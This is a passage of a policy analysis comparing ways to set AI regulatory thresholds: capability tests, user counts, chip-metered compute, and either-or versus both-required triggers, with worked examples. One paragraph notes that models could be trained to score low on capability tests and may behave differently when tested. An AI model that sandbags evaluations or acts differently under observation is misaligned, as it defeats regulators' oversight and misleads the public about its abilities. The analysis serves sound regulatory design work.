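A law could apply to models that score above a set level on capability tests. Annex XIII of the AI Act already lists benchmark results among the grounds for designating a model. The Joint Research Centre's collection includes one study on identifying high-impact capabilities and another on safety benchmarks.

Of the alternatives, testing a model's capabilities comes closest to what legislators care about. It would cover a small model distilled from a large one, or a model that gained its abilities from better data, without anyone having to reconstruct the model's history. But a test needs at least a partly trained model, so it can't give a regulator notice before training starts.

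Test results also vary with the wording of the questions and the tools a model may use. Suppose a rule applies at a score of 60% on 200 questions, and a model would get 62% right on average. It would score below 60% about 26% of the time. If the developer could try three different sets of questions and choose which result to submit, it would have a 59% chance of getting at least one score below 60%. It therefore matters a great deal whether the developer or the regulator runs the test.

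A developer could also train a model to do badly on the tests, or submit a different version from the one it sells. Models may behave differently when tested. Erben and colleagues suggest combining many benchmarks into one score, standardizing the instructions given to the model and recording which version was tested. These steps would make cheating harder, but a low score would still be weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because the testers may have failed to elicit it.

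Some changes that developers make to pass a test would be welcome. If a developer removes a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses, and the knowledge is really gone, the rule has worked. But if a customer can restore that knowledge with a little fine-tuning, the model resembles a fishing boat engine with a power limit that the owner can remove after the inspection.

Ball and Ramakrishnan raise the more basic objection that if finding a dangerous capability brings new duties, developers have a reason not to look for one, and the public depends on them to look. They would accept a trigger for models that clearly show highly dangerous capabilities, but would write it cautiously while researchers disagree about what to measure. A regulator could reduce the problem by testing models itself or by requiring every company above a certain size to run the tests. The second option would require another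 threshold, for company size.

### Number of users

To apply Annex XIII's threshold of 10,000 registered business users, the Commission needs a count that the provider holds and nobody else can easily check.

The number of business users depends on who counts as a user. Suppose 4,000 firms buy a model directly and 8,000 more use it inside another company's software. The provider's register might show only 4,001 business users: the 4,000 direct buyers and the software company. A provider could lower its count by selling more through resellers. For a model that people download and run on their own machines, there may be no register.

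The EU has already had a dispute of this kind under the Digital Services Act, which puts stricter duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users. The fashion retailer Zalando had more than 83 million, but argued that only about 31 million counted because the others had not seen offers from outside sellers. The EU's General Court rejected this argument in September 2025 because Zalando could not show which users had seen those offers. In effect, the court held the company's incomplete records against it, and an AI regulator could adopt the same rule for resellers.

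User numbers indicate how many people a failure could affect. They are a poor measure of whether a model could help someone build a weapon, because that takes only one user. A model that a company keeps for its own researchers has no registered business users, so a threshold based on those users would not cover it.

### Compute metered by chips or registered clusters

Another possibility is to keep compute as the measure but take the counting away from the developer. A meter in or beside each chip would count operations as the chip performs them, much as an electricity meter counts kilowatt-hours. Ansari describes three designs:

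| Design | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security blocks | Thousands of tiny circuits spread over the chip reduce an allowance with each authorised computation | Each block is physically exposed |
| Guarantee processor | A second processor in a sealed enclosure watches everything that enters and leaves the AI chip | One successful break-in defeats it, and it may slow the chip |
| Existing counters | The regulator reads the performance counters that chips such as the H100 already have | Their makers built them for finding faults, and software can reach them |

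The blocks would take up little room. Ten thousand of them, with fewer than 40,000 transistors each, would use at most 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Developing them is harder. In April 2026 Ansari rated on-chip metering as still requiring research and found no working prototype. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years before enough chips have the meters. If chip makers began now, enough chips would have them some time between 2032 and 2034. Until then, developers could train on the millions of chips already sold without meters.

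A regulator could start sooner by requiring the owner of every large group of chips to register it and file regular readings from the existing counters and the software that assigns jobs to chips. Ansari considers these counters good enough for near-term domestic rules where the companies cooperate. A cloud company's readings would be third-party reports, like its bills. A developer that owns its cluster would still be reporting on itself, but to misreport its compute it would have to falsify readings throughout the run instead of one total at the end.

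Even a perfect meter would not produce the figure that current laws require. It would record the operations a chip performed, but whether an operation belongs to a particular model depends on how the developer used the result. The developer could still attribute part of a training run to failed experiments without contradicting the meter's records, as it could with the chip-hours on a cloud company's bill.

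Linking operations to a model would take more than counting them. Under a 2023 proposal by Yonadav Shavit, chips would occasionally store a fingerprint of the model weights they were working on. The developer would later have to show an inspector a training history that explains those fingerprints. Erben and colleagues think such a system could be very effective, but it would need inspections and a record of where every chip went.

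A simpler option would be to change the rule so that a company's duties depend on all the operations it performs in a year. Nobody would then have to assign operations to models, and the company would gain nothing by calling training an experiment. Meters therefore suit a company threshold of the kind Ball and Ramakrishnan propose better than a model threshold. The company threshold would have to be much higher, because it would also cover companies that train little but answer many customers' questions.

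Metering corrects the compute figures that developers declare, but it does not make compute thresholds a better guide to risk, because compute is still only weakly linked to danger.

### Joining two triggers with "or" or with "and"

Since each measure has gaps, legislators can combine two of them. If the duties apply when a developer crosses either threshold, it has to stay below both to avoid them. If they apply only when it crosses both, staying below one is enough.

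Casper and colleagues recommend separate triggers for compute and cost because avoiding one tends to push a developer towards the other. For example, data written by people takes no computation but is more expensive than data written by a model, which takes a lot. Swapping one for the other can therefore lower a developer's compute or its cost, but not both. Each measure can also fill gaps in the other. A developer that buys answers from another company's closed model may not know how much compute they took, but the invoice shows what they cost.

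An either-or rule also makes misreporting harder. Suppose a developer above both thresholds has a 60% chance of getting away with a false compute figure and a 30% chance with a false cost figure. If the two are independent, the developer has an 18% chance of evading an either-or rule, because both lies must succeed. If the rule instead requires crossing both thresholds, the developer can falsify only the compute figure and has a 60% chance of evading it. The advantage of the either-or rule would be smaller where the same records reveal both figures.

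A rule that covers companies meeting either the compute threshold or a second threshold reaches more companies, including some it shouldn't. If the second threshold were the $500 million in revenue, the rule would cover every large company in the country, even those that have never trained a model. The second measure therefore has to be specific to AI, such as development cost. The American states required companies to meet both the compute and revenue thresholds because they wanted to spare small developers, and the design does that.

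### One developer under both designs

An invented developer has trained a model with 1.15 × 10^26 operations. At $70 million for 10^26, the compute cost about $80 million. The developer also paid experts $60 million to write training data, and its revenue is $540 million. The both-required rule applies above 10^26 operations and $500 million of revenue. The either-or rule applies above 10^26 operations or $100 million of development cost, including data:

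| What the developer does | Compute | Development cost | Revenue | Both required | Either-or |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.15 × 10^26 | $140 million | $540 million | Covered | Covered |
| Delays some sales until January | 1.15 × 10^26 | $140 million | $495 million | Escapes | Covered |
| Replaces synthetic data with experts' work | 9.9 × 10^25 | $169 million | $540 million | Escapes | Covered |
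| Replaces experts' work with synthetic data | 1.25 × 10^26 | $97 million | $540 million | Covered | Covered |
| Cuts both compute and data | 9.9 × 10^25 | $99 million | $540 million | Escapes | Escapes |

Under the both-required rule, the developer can escape by sending some invoices later, without changing its model. To escape the either-or rule honestly, it has to give up 14% of its training compute and half of its expert data. That would probably make the model weaker, which is what the threshold is supposed to achieve. The either-or rule therefore does better on the test drawn from Nvidia's redesigned chips, because a company has to give up more useful performance to escape it.

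The comparison depends partly on the choice of second measure, since revenue has nothing to do with how the developer trained the model. If the rule instead required both compute and development cost to meet their thresholds, invoicing late would not help the developer avoid it, but either of the two data swaps still could.

### Mixed designs proposed in 2026

*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would cover a company only if it meets two thresholds: 10^26 operations for one model and $100 million spent on training all models in the past year. The test includes models still in training and those used only internally, and it doesn't depend on sales. However, a company that trained one model of 10^26 operations a year at Heim and Koessler's price would spend only $70 million and fall below the spending threshold,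 as would one that spread $160 million evenly over two years.

Anthropic (2026), which would itself be covered, proposes covering developers that exceed 10^25 operations and also have either $500 million of AI revenue or $1 billion a year of AI research spending. A year earlier, Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* had suggested a revenue figure of about $100 million. The spending alternative covers rich developers without sales. AI revenue is easier to game than total revenue, because a company that sells an AI assistant as part of an office software package has to decide how much of the price is for the assistant.

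The low compute threshold in this proposal makes it harder for large developers to avoid coverage by underreporting. The invented developer could get below 10^26 by hiding 14% of its operations, which an outsider might never notice, but it would have to hide 91% to get below 10^25. Combining a low compute threshold with a high financial one leaves the largest developers so far above the compute threshold that a false figure below it would be hard to believe. The financial figure then mostly determines which developers are covered, and outside auditors can check it more easily.

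ARI and Anthropic want regular reviews of the thresholds and expect capability tests to become part of the definition later. Erben and colleagues warn that developers could game reviews. If a regulator set the threshold at a tenth of the largest known training run, a leading developer could raise it by announcing a bigger run. Claiming 10^27 operations instead of 5 × 10^26 would raise the threshold from 5 × 10^25 to 10^26 and exempt the developer's models that fall between those two figures. Companies can also time their runs around a fixed review date. Erben and colleagues lean towards a permanent body that assesses the field continuously, because it would build up expertise and could respond quickly to breakthroughs. They acknowledge that developers could still influence such a body by choosing what to disclose and when.

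### How the alternatives compare

In the table, E marks judgements based on measurements or actual cases, some from outside AI, and A marks judgements based only on argument.

| Measure | Who produces the number | What a developer can choose or hide | Likely new gaming | How well it tracks risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Company accountants, usually with outside auditors | Timing, gross or net sales (A) | Hidden sales in small firms (E); delayed sales in large ones (A) | Poorly; misses rich developers without sales (A) |
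| Research spending | Company accountants | Which work counts as AI research (A) | Discounts in return for shares (A) | Fairly well for a company's conduct, poorly for cheap models (A) |
| Development cost | Developer, or cloud company if it rents | Price of its own chips (E) | Long write-off periods, cheap synthetic data (A) | Like compute, but drifts as prices fall (E) |
| Capability tests | Developer, regulator or outside tester | Choice of test and version (A) | Deliberately low scores; not testing at all (A) | Best in principle (A), but scores are unstable (E) |
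| Number of users | Provider | Who counts as a user (E) | Selling through resellers (A) | Shows exposure, not capability (A) |
| Metered compute | Chip or cluster owner | Which model the operations belong to (A) | Calling training an experiment; using chips without meters (A) | Same as compute (A) |
| Compute or cost | As for each measure | Has to get both figures down (A) | Little without weakening the model (A) | Better than either alone, but covers more harmless models (A) |
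| Compute and revenue | As for each measure | Has to get only one figure down (A) | Whichever adjustment is cheaper (A) | Misses any developer below one line (A) |
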